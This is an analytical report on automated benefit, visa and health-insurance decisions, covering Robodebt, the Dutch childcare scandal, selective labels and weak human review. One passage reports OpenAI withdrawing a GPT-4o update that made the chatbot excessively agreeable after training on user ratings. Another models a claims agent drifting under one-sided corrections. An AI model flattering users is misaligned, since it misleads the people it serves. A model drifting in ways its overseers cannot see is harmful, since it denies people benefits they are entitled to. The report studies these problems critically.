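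The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted to save A$4.77 billion, but the Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The 2025 compensation takes the loss above A$1 billion. These figures do not include the time people spent looking for old payslips or the distress the scheme caused. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

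### Reforms to automated decisions and the tribunal

Two of the Commission's recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. In the first, the Commission asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework, with a clear way to seek review, plain explanations of how automation works, and published rules that outside experts can examine. In the second, it asks the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated systems.

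The audit power is the more important response to Robodebt's main weakness. People already had a right of review, and the Commission concluded that individual reviews could have no meaningful effect on a failure of this size. An auditor could examine debts that nobody had contested and compare the averaged incomes with real pay records. Neither recommendation requires an employee to approve a debt before it takes effect, so a future scheme could satisfy both and still raise debts by default.

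The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023. A year later, the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both as ongoing. In March 2026 Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, was still calling for a legislated framework with mandatory safeguards and oversight, which suggests the main legal reform had not happened.

The legislation that replaced the tribunal requires the new one to publish decisions with significant legal conclusions or policy implications, and requires its president to tell ministers about systemic problems. The new tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing. A senior panel can decide important issues, and most tribunal members must then take the panel's decisions into account. Kyrou, the judge who headed the old tribunal, argued that these changes together would be enough to stop another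 Robodebt.

They would make it harder to keep 431 rulings private. But Kyrou acknowledged that the department could have avoided a decision by the senior panel. An agency that cancels a debt whenever someone seriously challenges it, as the department tried to do with Masterton, may still prevent a general ruling. The duty to report systemic problems is a better safeguard then, provided the tribunal notices the pattern of cancelled debts.

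### Automatic cancellations and suspensions since Robodebt

After the Commission reported, Community Legal Centres Australia warned in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that some decisions to suspend payments, which left people without income, were still automated. A case involving job seekers soon supported that concern.

Australian job seekers must meet requirements such as attending appointments, and the government can cancel their payments if they do not. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel, so that they could consider a person's circumstances, but the software continued to cancel payments automatically. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that 964 people had their payments cancelled this way between April 2022 and July 2024.

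The defect resembles the one in VA's burial claims system, where the software was not updated after the law changed. Far fewer people were affected than under Robodebt, but losing a whole payment can be more urgent than receiving a demand for an old debt. Nobody considered the circumstances of these 964 people as the law required, but the figure does not show how many would have kept their payments if an official had done so.

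The UK case is closer to Robodebt because it began with faulty inferences from another agency's data. In 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, used Home Office travel records to look for families who had left the country and were no longer entitled to child benefit. It suspended payments to about 23,500 families and asked them to prove they still lived in the UK. But the records could miss a return journey, for example when a family flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin. The authority later found well over half of the families were still entitled.

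A missing record of someone's return to the UK is weak evidence that they emigrated, just as an annual average is weak evidence of fortnightly income. The tax authority already held payroll records that could show whether a parent was still working in the UK. Checking them before suspending payments would have cleared many families without requiring anything from them, but would not have helped parents who had no job.

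## Sending only flagged cases to staff, and learning from what they find

Robodebt and MiDAS issued debts and penalties with little or no review by staff. The Dutch childcare benefit system became part of one of the worst benefits scandals in Europe despite using an approach that looks safer, in which a model scored applications and employees examined those with the highest scores. The results of those examinations became training data for the model, which raises a problem that the earlier cases did not.

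### How the Dutch model chose applications

The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, explains how the office used its risk model from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month, before payments went out, software drafted decisions on new applications and on changes to existing ones. The model scored each draft from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. An error could be an honest mistake, so a high score was not a finding of fraud.

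The office built the model from applications that staff had already judged correct or incorrect. It looked for differences between the two groups, such as more errors among families who lived over 10 kilometres from their childcare, and converted these differences into points. Other indicators included income, the number of children, existing benefit debts and whether the applicant had a partner. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

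Staff checked only the highest-scoring applications, and the number they checked depended on how many staff were available. An employee told the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that the top 100 went to staff, according to the authority's *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The office described a slightly different rule, under which staff received every application scoring above 0.8 plus the next highest. The software turned the remaining drafts into formal decisions and made the payments.

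The employees who checked an application saw neither its score nor the reason for its selection. A high score therefore could not sway them directly, but they also had no specific doubt to resolve and could not tell the parent what looked wrong. They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed incorrect. The office could wrongly cut the benefit if the parent did not send the documents or the office failed to record them properly.

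Being selected delayed payments even for parents who had made no mistake. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. Existing recipients kept getting their old amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested. When the office designed a replacement in 2020, it decided that staff should know why the system had selected an application and should tell the applicant. It tried this on 500 rent benefit applications in 2021.

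### Separating the model from the law and the fraud teams

The model cannot have selected most of the scandal's victims if staff checked about 100 applications a month. Over 79 months, that makes roughly 7,900 checks, while the government has recognised almost 44,000 parents as victims. Even if every check had harmed a different family, the model would have selected less than a fifth of the victims. Staff may have checked more applications in some months, but other causes mattered more.

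One problem was the law, or at least how the office and the courts read it. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers €9,000, and the parent must pay the other €1,000 but has proof of paying only €700. A proportional rule would recognise costs of €9,700, reduce the benefit to €8,730 and reclaim €270. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she had not met the conditions and owed the full €9,000. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, abandoned that reading in October 2019.

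The all-or-nothing reading also defeated the model's stated purpose, which was to catch errors early so that parents would not build up large debts. The Ministerie van Financiën concedes that the checks themselves often led to large debts, because a small mistake could cost a family its whole entitlement. An accurate model would have made this worse by finding more small mistakes.

From 2013 a joint fraud team known as CAF also investigated organised abuse, usually by looking into childcare organisations rather than individual families. Parents came under suspicion because of the organisation they used, whatever their risk score. The compensation scheme now looks for signs such as stopping a benefit without an individual assessment, demanding too many documents, or rejecting a claim over the slightest irregularity. These signs all concern how officials treated parents once they were under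 scrutiny, however that came about.

The model did affect who came under scrutiny. Among its 1,000 highest scores, the office found too many single parents, people without Dutch nationality, city residents and families with incomes below €20,000. *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (NL Times, 2021) reported that families with high incomes escaped these inspections. Part of the pattern arose because poorer families receive larger benefits, so more money is at stake in each application. The ministry accepts that bias may also have contributed. Either way, the model directed checks towards the families who would owe the most under the all-or-nothing reading and were least able to pay.

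### What parliament and the data protection authority found

In December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee reported in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the handling of childcare benefit had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The Dutch cabinet responded on 15 January 2021 that it felt deep shame, and resigned the same day.

A broader inquiry into fraud policy published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in February 2024. According to Van Baarle (2024), in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle*, the inquiry found that agencies had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment when they used data to fight fraud, and that some groups came under suspicion more often. It also warned that another such scandal could happen tomorrow. Stultiens (2024), in *Vragen van het lid Stultiens*, cited this warning when he asked the prime minister why reform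 was taking so long.

The data protection authority found three violations in the office's handling of nationality data. The office had kept second nationalities of Dutch citizens that it did not need, had used Dutch citizenship as an indicator in the model, and had used nationality to look for organised fraud. The authority judged the last two discriminatory and fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

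Press accounts often treat the first two violations as one. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the system still listed 1.4 million people as dual nationals in May 2018 and that this affected their chances of getting benefits. But the model treated dual nationals with a Dutch passport as Dutch and added risk only for people with no Dutch nationality. The authority could not, however, rule out that the fraud teams' searches included second nationalities.

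The authority is still supervising how the tax service selects people for checks. It urgently asked the service to provide a plan by December 2025 for testing its selection tools, and assessed that plan in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026).

### Compensation, and a new rule that checks only rejections

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). A recognised parent receives at least €30,000. Ministers told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament, that the average is about €40,400, although some 60% received only the minimum. These payments totalled more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025.

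The scheme has its own asymmetric escalation rule. Before the compensation office can reject a parent's claim for one or more years, an independent committee must give its advice. The committee does not examine decisions to recognise a parent. It has dealt with about 34,500 cases, and in 2025 it disagreed with the office in just over 3% of cases.

Wrong rejections were a reasonable worry, since about 14,740 parents, a third of all those eventually recognised as victims, failed a quick first test and were recognised only after a full assessment. But at least 20,000 other parents may have received compensation without being victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which drew on internal documents and seven people closely involved.

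Some parents said the tax authority had stopped their benefit without first writing to them. The government decided to believe them, assuming that its records of letters were incomplete. According to NRC's sources, officials warned from the start that the records showed many of these letters had gone out. The sources say political leaders blocked the use of the records because they feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again. Government auditors later found no reason to doubt the records' accuracy.

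In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the state secretary rejected the report as incorrect and incomplete. She pointed out that a record of a standard letter does not show whether or how a parent replied, and that parents often qualify for several reasons at once. Both are fair objections to treating every such letter as proof that a parent was not a victim. But the ministry never recorded how many recognitions depended on a missing letter, so it has no better number. She refuses to repeat all the assessments, which would frighten parents and delay the remaining work. Re-examining a random sample, with a promise that nobody in it would lose money, would avoid most of that disruption and give at least a rough estimate.

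Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further damage, such as lost income or a lost home. More than 20,000 had applied by June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation most parents choose to handle these claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that by October the scheme was expected to miss its deadline, and that each year of delay would cost about €200 million.

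### Why checked cases give a false picture of the rest

Suppose a model ranks 10,000 claims and staff check the top 1,000. They find 100 errors, a rate of 10%. Nobody checks the other 9,000 claims, which have a true error rate of 5% and so contain another 450 errors. Staff therefore miss 82% of the 550 errors.

The model in this example works, in that a flagged claim is twice as likely as an unflagged one to contain an error. But it catches only 18% of errors. The agency's records contain 100 errors, all in claims the model flagged, so a manager might conclude that it catches every error. Rotterdam had a similar arrangement. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found that from 2017 to 2021 the city ranked all 30,000 of its welfare recipients with a machine-learning model and chose whom to investigate from the top 10%.

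Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A label is the true answer for a case, such as whether a claim contained an error, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their main example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Similarly, a benefits agency usually learns whether a claim was right only by checking it.

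Medical researchers use a related term, verification bias, for the distortion in a test's measured accuracy when doctors mainly verify positive results. Suppose the agency also checks 200 of the 9,000 unflagged claims at random and finds 10 errors. Pooling these claims with the flagged ones without adjustment gives badly wrong results, because the agency has checked every flagged claim but only one in 45 of the others. Counting each randomly checked claim 45 times corrects this.

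| | Adding the checks together | Counting each random check 45 times |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in flagged claims | 100 | 100 |
| Errors in unflagged claims | 10 | 450 |
| Share of errors the model flagged | 91% | 18% |
| Share of correct claims it left alone | 17% | 90% |

The uncorrected figures greatly overstate both the share of errors the model catches and the share of correct claims it flags. The correction works only because every unflagged claim had some chance of being checked. If staff never check claims that score below 0.2, no weighting can recover the error rate among them.

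The Dutch model's history suggests that an agency can correct excessive suspicion of a group without such checks, because the suspicion leads staff to review the group's files. Excessive trust goes uncorrected because nobody opens the files that would disprove it. At first, lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, which sent more of these applicants' files to staff, who found many of them correct. As the office added these results to the training data, the indicator lost its predictive value, and the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. (The ministry thinks better help for applicants may also have contributed.)

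Even that correction took five years, and it depended on staff labelling cases accurately. If the office recorded an application as incorrect because it had lost the parent's documents, retraining would have made the model more likely to flag similar parents. The office also checked some applications at random over the years, but the ministry's letter to parliament doesn't give their number or the results. When the office started on a new system in 2020, it decided not to reuse any of the old examples.

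### What random checks revealed about students and Swedish parents

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a similar system to find students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it scored students on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. Staff then chose whom to investigate, often with a home visit.

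DUO also checked a few hundred students at random, so outsiders could examine whether the three criteria predicted misuse among students in general. In *Preventing Prejudice* (2024), the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit used group statistics from the national statistics office and found that students with a non-European migration background were overrepresented among those DUO selected, though the profile did not use migration background directly. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (2025), Holstege and colleagues analysed the scores of more than 250,000 students. Their method found groups with unusually high scores without using anyone's background and pointed to the same disparity.

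The random checks are still necessary with the larger dataset, which shows whom the profile flagged, because only a check shows who had broken the rules. But the random samples were small. If 4% of students misuse the grant, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. That is enough to estimate a rough overall rate, but far too few to compare migrant and other students.

The minister apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. That November the government set aside €61 million to repay fines and reclaimed grants to more than 10,000 students. The repayment covered even students who had broken the rules, because the government concluded that it could not rely on evidence from a discriminatory selection.

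Sweden offers a better test because its random sample was larger. The Swedish social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning model to select parents for investigation from those claiming a benefit for staying home with a sick child. Its inspectorate obtained data on roughly 6,000 claims investigated in 2017. The model had selected about 5,000 of them, and about 1,000 had been selected at random. The random sample shows how common errors were in each group of parents, which can't be determined from the flagged claims alone.

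The inspectorate concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected the analysis and kept using the model. In 2024 the newsroom that had investigated Rotterdam's system and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of the data, which found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree, and was more likely to flag them wrongly. By late 2025 the agency had stopped using the model, after Sweden's data protection authority began to examine it. The random sample had made the problem measurable at least seven years earlier, so good measurement does not guarantee that an agency will act on the results.

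### How an agent drifts when corrections come from one side

Developers may respond to an AI agent's mistakes by retraining the model, adjusting a threshold, adding past cases to the agent's memory or rewriting its instructions. Under an asymmetric escalation rule, the corrections that inform these changes come mostly from the type of decision it sends to staff for review.

In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, people review every denial. They overturn 3,340 denials in the first year, so every correction the agent receives is to grant a claim it had denied. Suppose the agency then adjusts the agent twice. Each adjustment halves the number of entitled claimants it wrongly denies, but raises by half the share of unentitled claimants it wrongly pays, because some of them resemble entitled claimants. The sizes of these changes are invented, and the reviewers are as accurate as before.

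| | Before | After one adjustment | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials by the agent | 3,500 | 1,750 | 875 |
| Wrongful grants by the agent | 3,000 | 4,500 | 6,750 |
| Share of refusals overturned | 11.0% | 7.0% | 4.8% |
| Errors left after review | 4,240 | 5,360 | 7,390 |

The agency sees a smaller share of refusals overturned after each adjustment, so it has good reason to think the agent is improving. But the number of errors left after review rises by almost three quarters. Stopping after one adjustment might still make sense if a wrongful denial does much more harm than a wrongful grant.

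The drift is also hard to reverse. Once the agent starts granting a certain kind of claim, reviewers no longer see those claims, so nobody can report that the change was a mistake. Using the refusals that reviewers upheld, as well as those they overturned, slows the drift because some of the feedback then supports refusing. But the agent still gets no feedback on the claims it already grants.

An agent adjusted only on detected overpayments drifts the other way, becoming stricter, because every correction is for a claim it should have refused. A refused claim cannot produce an overpayment, so the overpayment figures improve whether the new refusals are right or wrong. Wrongful denials appear only if claimants appeal, and the agency might not use appeal results to adjust the agent. The agent could eventually refuse many entitled people while its developers report steady progress.

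The mathematical version of this problem is called apple tasting. In *Apple Tasting* (2000), Helmbold, Littlestone and Long describe a learner that accepts or rejects items one at a time and learns whether an item was good only if it accepts it. If it wrongly classifies green apples as bad, it rejects them all and never gets the feedback that would correct it. For an agency that reviews only refusals, refusing a claim corresponds to accepting an apple, so the agency doesn't find its mistakes among the claims it grants.

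The solution is to taste some apples that look bad, at the risk of a mistake each time. *Apple Tasting: Combinatorial Dimensions and Minimax Rates* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many mistakes a good learner makes, assuming that some rule in a known set classifies every item perfectly. With full feedback, the number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit or keeps growing in proportion to the number of items. With apple-tasting feedback, there is a third possibility, which is that mistakes grow with the square root of the number of items. Ignoring constants, that means about 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in a million, so the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. In these cases, one-sided feedback slows learning but doesn't prevent it, provided the learner keeps testing its own beliefs. An agency would do this by randomly auditing cases that its rule doesn't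 send to staff.

In *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2025) extend the idea to systems that express uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers. The system they study learns the true answer only if the set contains it. Their method starts with wide sets and narrows them as evidence accumulates, so that the system does not rule out the right answer before observing it. For a claims agent, the corresponding policy would be to start with broad human review and reduce it only where the results justify it. The method's guarantees assume that new cases resemble old ones, which may fail when a benefit rule changes or fraudsters learn what the agent approves.

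There seems to be no published measurement of this drift in a deployed agent that decides claims. The closest evidence from a deployed AI system is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made the chatbot excessively agreeable. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that previously kept the tendency in check. Users could rate answers either way, so the feedback was skewed but not strictly one-sided. The case still shows that feedback from the people a system serves can push it towards pleasing them, and that a developer can release the result before noticing. A claims agent that learns from complaints would face similar pressure.

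## What the human reviewer adds

The example of 100,000 claims assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the wrong decisions they receive. In practice, the share depends on what the case file contains, how long the reviewer has, how much effort it takes to disagree, and whether the reviewer can still change the outcome. There is field evidence on each of these factors from UK visa offices, and US health insurance provides a test of a stricter rule, under which only a clinician may refuse care.

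### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice or warnings without checking them enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some also had a computer aid that told them when to act. The aid was usually right, and the students knew the gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, while students with only the gauges missed 3% of those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students using it followed the instruction about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

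Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three affected cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. That is a serious loss, but it also implies that the doctors often rejected the bad advice.

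### What the case file lets a reviewer notice

Reviewers also miss errors when no computer is involved. *Entry Clearance Decision-Making*, a 2011 report by Vine, the UK's chief inspector of borders, covered almost 1,500 visa refusals from around the world. Managers had reviewed 475 of them, and inspectors still found poor decision-making in 144 (30%). Inspectors thought the errors might have undermined the refusal in only 34 of those 144 cases, or 7% of all the refusals managers had reviewed.

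Subtracting these cases from the totals leaves roughly 1,000 refusals that no manager had reviewed. About 37% of them contained poor decision-making, and 10% had errors that might have undermined the refusal. Review seems to have made little difference, but the sample contained only refusals, so like Michigan's figures it leaves out the errors that reviewers caught. We therefore can't calculate what share of errors managers caught, though the 144 cases show that they missed many.

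Some of the missed evidence was in the file. An officer in Abuja refused a child a visa for lack of proof that she was related to her mother, and a manager upheld the refusal, although the application included a birth certificate. A more careful reading would have caught that mistake.

Someone who reads only the file will miss other errors. In 235 cases, officers refused applicants for not supplying information that the applicants could not have known they needed. One applicant in Amman showed that her family had enough money for the trip, but the officer refused her partly because she had not shown where the money came from. A manager who checks that refusal against the file will find that the evidence is missing. The remedy is to ask the applicant, as an officer in Ottawa did before deciding a similar case.

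Sometimes a file contains too little for anyone to review the decision. Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, could not confirm from the retained documents that 81 of 409 sampled decisions were reasonable. Official guidance was to keep only a note explaining the decision, without supporting documents, when a low-risk applicant received a visa. At the Croydon office in south London, 25 of 40 sampled notes were incomplete or generic, and 13 used almost the same stock paragraph, so a later reviewer would have had little to check.

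Reviewers contribute most when they bring in information that the first decision left out. Local staff in Algiers discovered false bank documents in two of the cases Bolt sampled. A manager in Croydon looked up a woman's earlier visa applications and found that she had visited her partner in the UK several times since 2011. The manager then removed the officer's claim that the couple might never have met, although the refusal stood on other grounds. An AI agent could search old applications itself, so a reviewer would add little by repeating the search and more by ringing an employer or asking the applicant to explain a gap.

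### How long a review takes

At the time of Bolt's inspection, Croydon expected an officer to decide 75 low-risk visitor applications a day, or 25 high-risk ones. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, that allows 6 minutes for a low-risk case and 18 for a high-risk one. Officers in Istanbul reached an average of 137 decisions a day in November 2016, or just over three minutes per decision, though senior managers said borrowed staff and longer days might explain part of the figure.

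The managers who checked these officers' decisions were also short of time. In January and February 2017, Croydon's five managers had to check more than 3,600 decisions, or about 18 each per working day, on top of their other duties. They completed most of the compulsory checks, and Bolt thought these were an effective safeguard in higher-risk cases. But many reviews looked superficial. In eight sampled cases at the two offices, a manager had recorded that the documents or notes were adequate when they were not.

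The most extreme allegation about review time concerns Cigna, a US health insurer. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that Cigna's software checked whether the test or treatment in each claim was on the company's list of those accepted for the diagnosis, and that doctors then signed off on rejecting the mismatches in batches. According to internal records, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In the same total time, about 100 hours, they could have given ten-minute reviews to 600 claims, or 0.2% of the total.

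Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and did not use AI. It also said the system ran after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. That answers the charge that the system delayed treatment, but not the charge that doctors refused claims without reading them. Patients sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had reviewed the claims.

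### The effort of disagreeing

A reviewer with enough time may still agree with the computer because agreeing is easier. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend immigration actions to its staff. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on a year of information requests, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The campaign group fears that busy officials will accept whatever the tool recommends.

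The Home Office's reply appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator. The department says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. An accepted recommendation has no effect until an official enters the action in a separate system. The department also checks a random sample of data from its rules every year. It says the tool suggests which case to work on next, not whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International disputes that the role is so limited, because training materials mention bail conditions and removals from the country.

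The ICO accepted the department's account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold documents, not measuring how officials behave. The extra step after acceptance is a safeguard because it gives the official another chance to stop, but it doesn't make accepting and rejecting equally easy. Written reasons for rejections can help developers find faulty rules, but the department could require a short reason for acceptances as well. The share of recommendations that officials reject, and how that share changes with their workload, would be better evidence of how they behave than the design of the form.

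An experiment supports part of Privacy International's concern. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some had to correct any error they flagged, which made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it. The study shows that extra work after disagreeing can discourage people from disagreeing, though immigration officials may respond differently because enforcement has much higher stakes than labelling data.

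At the visa offices that Bolt inspected, software rated each application green for low risk, amber for medium or red for high. The rules there also added work for disagreeing with the software, because managers had to check any decision that went against the rating before the applicant received it. The table shows what this meant for visitor visas in Croydon in January and February 2017, with numbers calculated from the percentages Bolt published.

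| Rating | Visas granted | Visas refused |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,066, no check required | 494, manager must check |
| Amber | 2,969, no check required | 693, no check required |
| Red | 3,120, manager must check | 3,301, no check required |

(Managers also had to check some cases for other reasons, such as suspected deception.)

This rule required a manager's approval only when an officer disagreed with the software's rating. An officer needed approval to grant a visa to a red applicant or to refuse one to a green applicant. Only 15% of decisions went against the rating. Bolt warned that officers might look for evidence that confirmed the rating, and that the checks would miss this because they covered only decisions that went against it. When inspectors disputed some decisions, managers appeared to defend them by citing the rating.

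Bolt's recommendation on this point concerned green applicants who received visas. The 3,301 red refusals deserved at least as much attention, because an officer who trusted a wrong red rating could refuse a genuine visitor without a second opinion. According to Privacy International, the Home Office agreed in 2020 to withdraw a visa streaming algorithm that discriminated by nationality, after campaigners threatened to sue.

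Officers granted nearly half of the red applications even though each grant needed a manager's approval, so they were not simply copying the software. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found something similar at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, during a period when a fault caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Call screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account, which the score did not include. Apparently, people can disagree with the software despite the extra effort when they have information of their own.

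### The power to change the outcome

A review can correct a decision too late to help the applicant. A delivery driver in Israel applied to visit the UK with his wife and son on a trip that his employer, a large soft drinks company, had arranged for 700 staff and family members. The visa office contacted the employer, who confirmed the details. The officer refused the visa anyway, partly for lack of evidence about the man's job and income. After Bolt's inspectors objected, the office reversed its decision in March 2017, but the group had already travelled. The employer would not pay for another trip, so the office refused him again in May.

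Both visa offices had also temporarily promoted officers to fill gaps among the managers, and some managers worried that these officers would hesitate to overrule their colleagues. Managers often corrected small errors without telling the officer responsible. One officer who had never received feedback assumed that all their decisions were correct. The same problem arises with an AI agent if reviewers can change its decisions but cannot report the cause of an error to its developers. The reviewers will keep correcting the same systematic error, and they will miss it in some cases.

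### Laws that let only a clinician refuse care

Several US states have responded to automated refusals of care by specifying who may make the decision. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified health professional must decide. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Arizona's wording more directly addresses the practice alleged at Cigna, where doctors were involved but did not read the claims. Neither law sets a minimum review time, so regulators would need records of how clinicians work to know whether insurers comply.

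In Medicare's WISeR pilot, the private companies that decide coverage requests must also have a clinician confirm each refusal on coverage grounds. A patient's doctor who resubmits a refused request can ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires that conversation to produce a decision, within 24 hours if there are complications. Human review probably adds most in this conversation, because the doctor can explain what the written request left out. But the conversation happens only if the doctor asks for it after a refusal.

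The companies' share of the savings works against the rule, although CMS's *WISeR payment methodology* allows payment only for refusals that stand after any resubmission or appeal. The amount depends on what Medicare normally spends on the service. Poor quality scores reduce the payment by only 5–10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for records of the pilot. If a refusal would normally earn a company $100, it would still earn $90 to $95 with poor scores, but nothing if the patient got it overturned. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to avoid wrongful refusals that patients will contest, but a much weaker one to avoid those that patients will accept.

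### WISeR's results in 2026

The pilot began on 1 January 2026, and CMS soon wrote to the companies about problems. Hanson describes letters to four of the six. In February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. In March, CMS told Virtix Health, which handles requests in Washington state, that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions". The New Jersey company took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes.

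According to official status reports that EFF obtained, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Ohio could have had the opposite problem. About a month before the launch, the company Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A rule that requires clinicians to review refusals would not have required human review of those approvals.

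These figures do not show what the clinicians contributed. A high refusal rate could mean that they carefully turned down unsuitable treatments or that they signed whatever the software proposed. To tell the difference, CMS would need to count how often clinicians approved requests that the software had recommended refusing. In a June letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked CMS how many requests the companies had approved, refused and dismissed, and how often people appealed. Those numbers would be useful but would not separate the clinicians' judgement from the software's.

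*Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) announced a study with the University of Minnesota. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that, compared with other states, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% in the first six months and other targeted services by about 20%. The use of other services did not change significantly. Medicare had targeted services it considered prone to waste, so some of the fall was probably an improvement. But the study could not determine whether patients had needed the care they went without, according to *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* (University of Minnesota). Some doctors may also have stopped requesting these treatments, and clinicians can review only the requests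 that doctors send.

Critics allege more than the official records establish. EFF argues that the companies may be refusing requests at unusually high rates, that AI recommendations influence the clinicians, and that the pilot has harmed patients. In feedback forms about the Ohio company, medical staff described patients crying in pain while they waited for approval. Tahir (2026) reported similar complaints in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. An April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two. CMS's own letters support the complaints about delay but do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

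Most of these accounts are about delays, which a clinician's review cannot prevent and may lengthen. The pilot's future is also uncertain. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but a House committee had already approved a bill that would cut off its funding. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Whether human review excuses a bad system

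Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that they can do harm. He argues that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect of them, so requiring human review creates a false sense of security. It lets an agency adopt a system that it could not otherwise justify, and when something goes wrong, the front-line reviewer takes the blame instead of the officials who chose the system. Green proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all, then produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public scrutiny.

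WISeR and IPIC illustrate his concern. CMS answers worries about AI and the companies' pay partly by citing the clinician's role, and the Home Office answers worries about IPIC by citing the caseworker's. Both descriptions may be accurate, but neither includes how often the clinician or caseworker changes the result.

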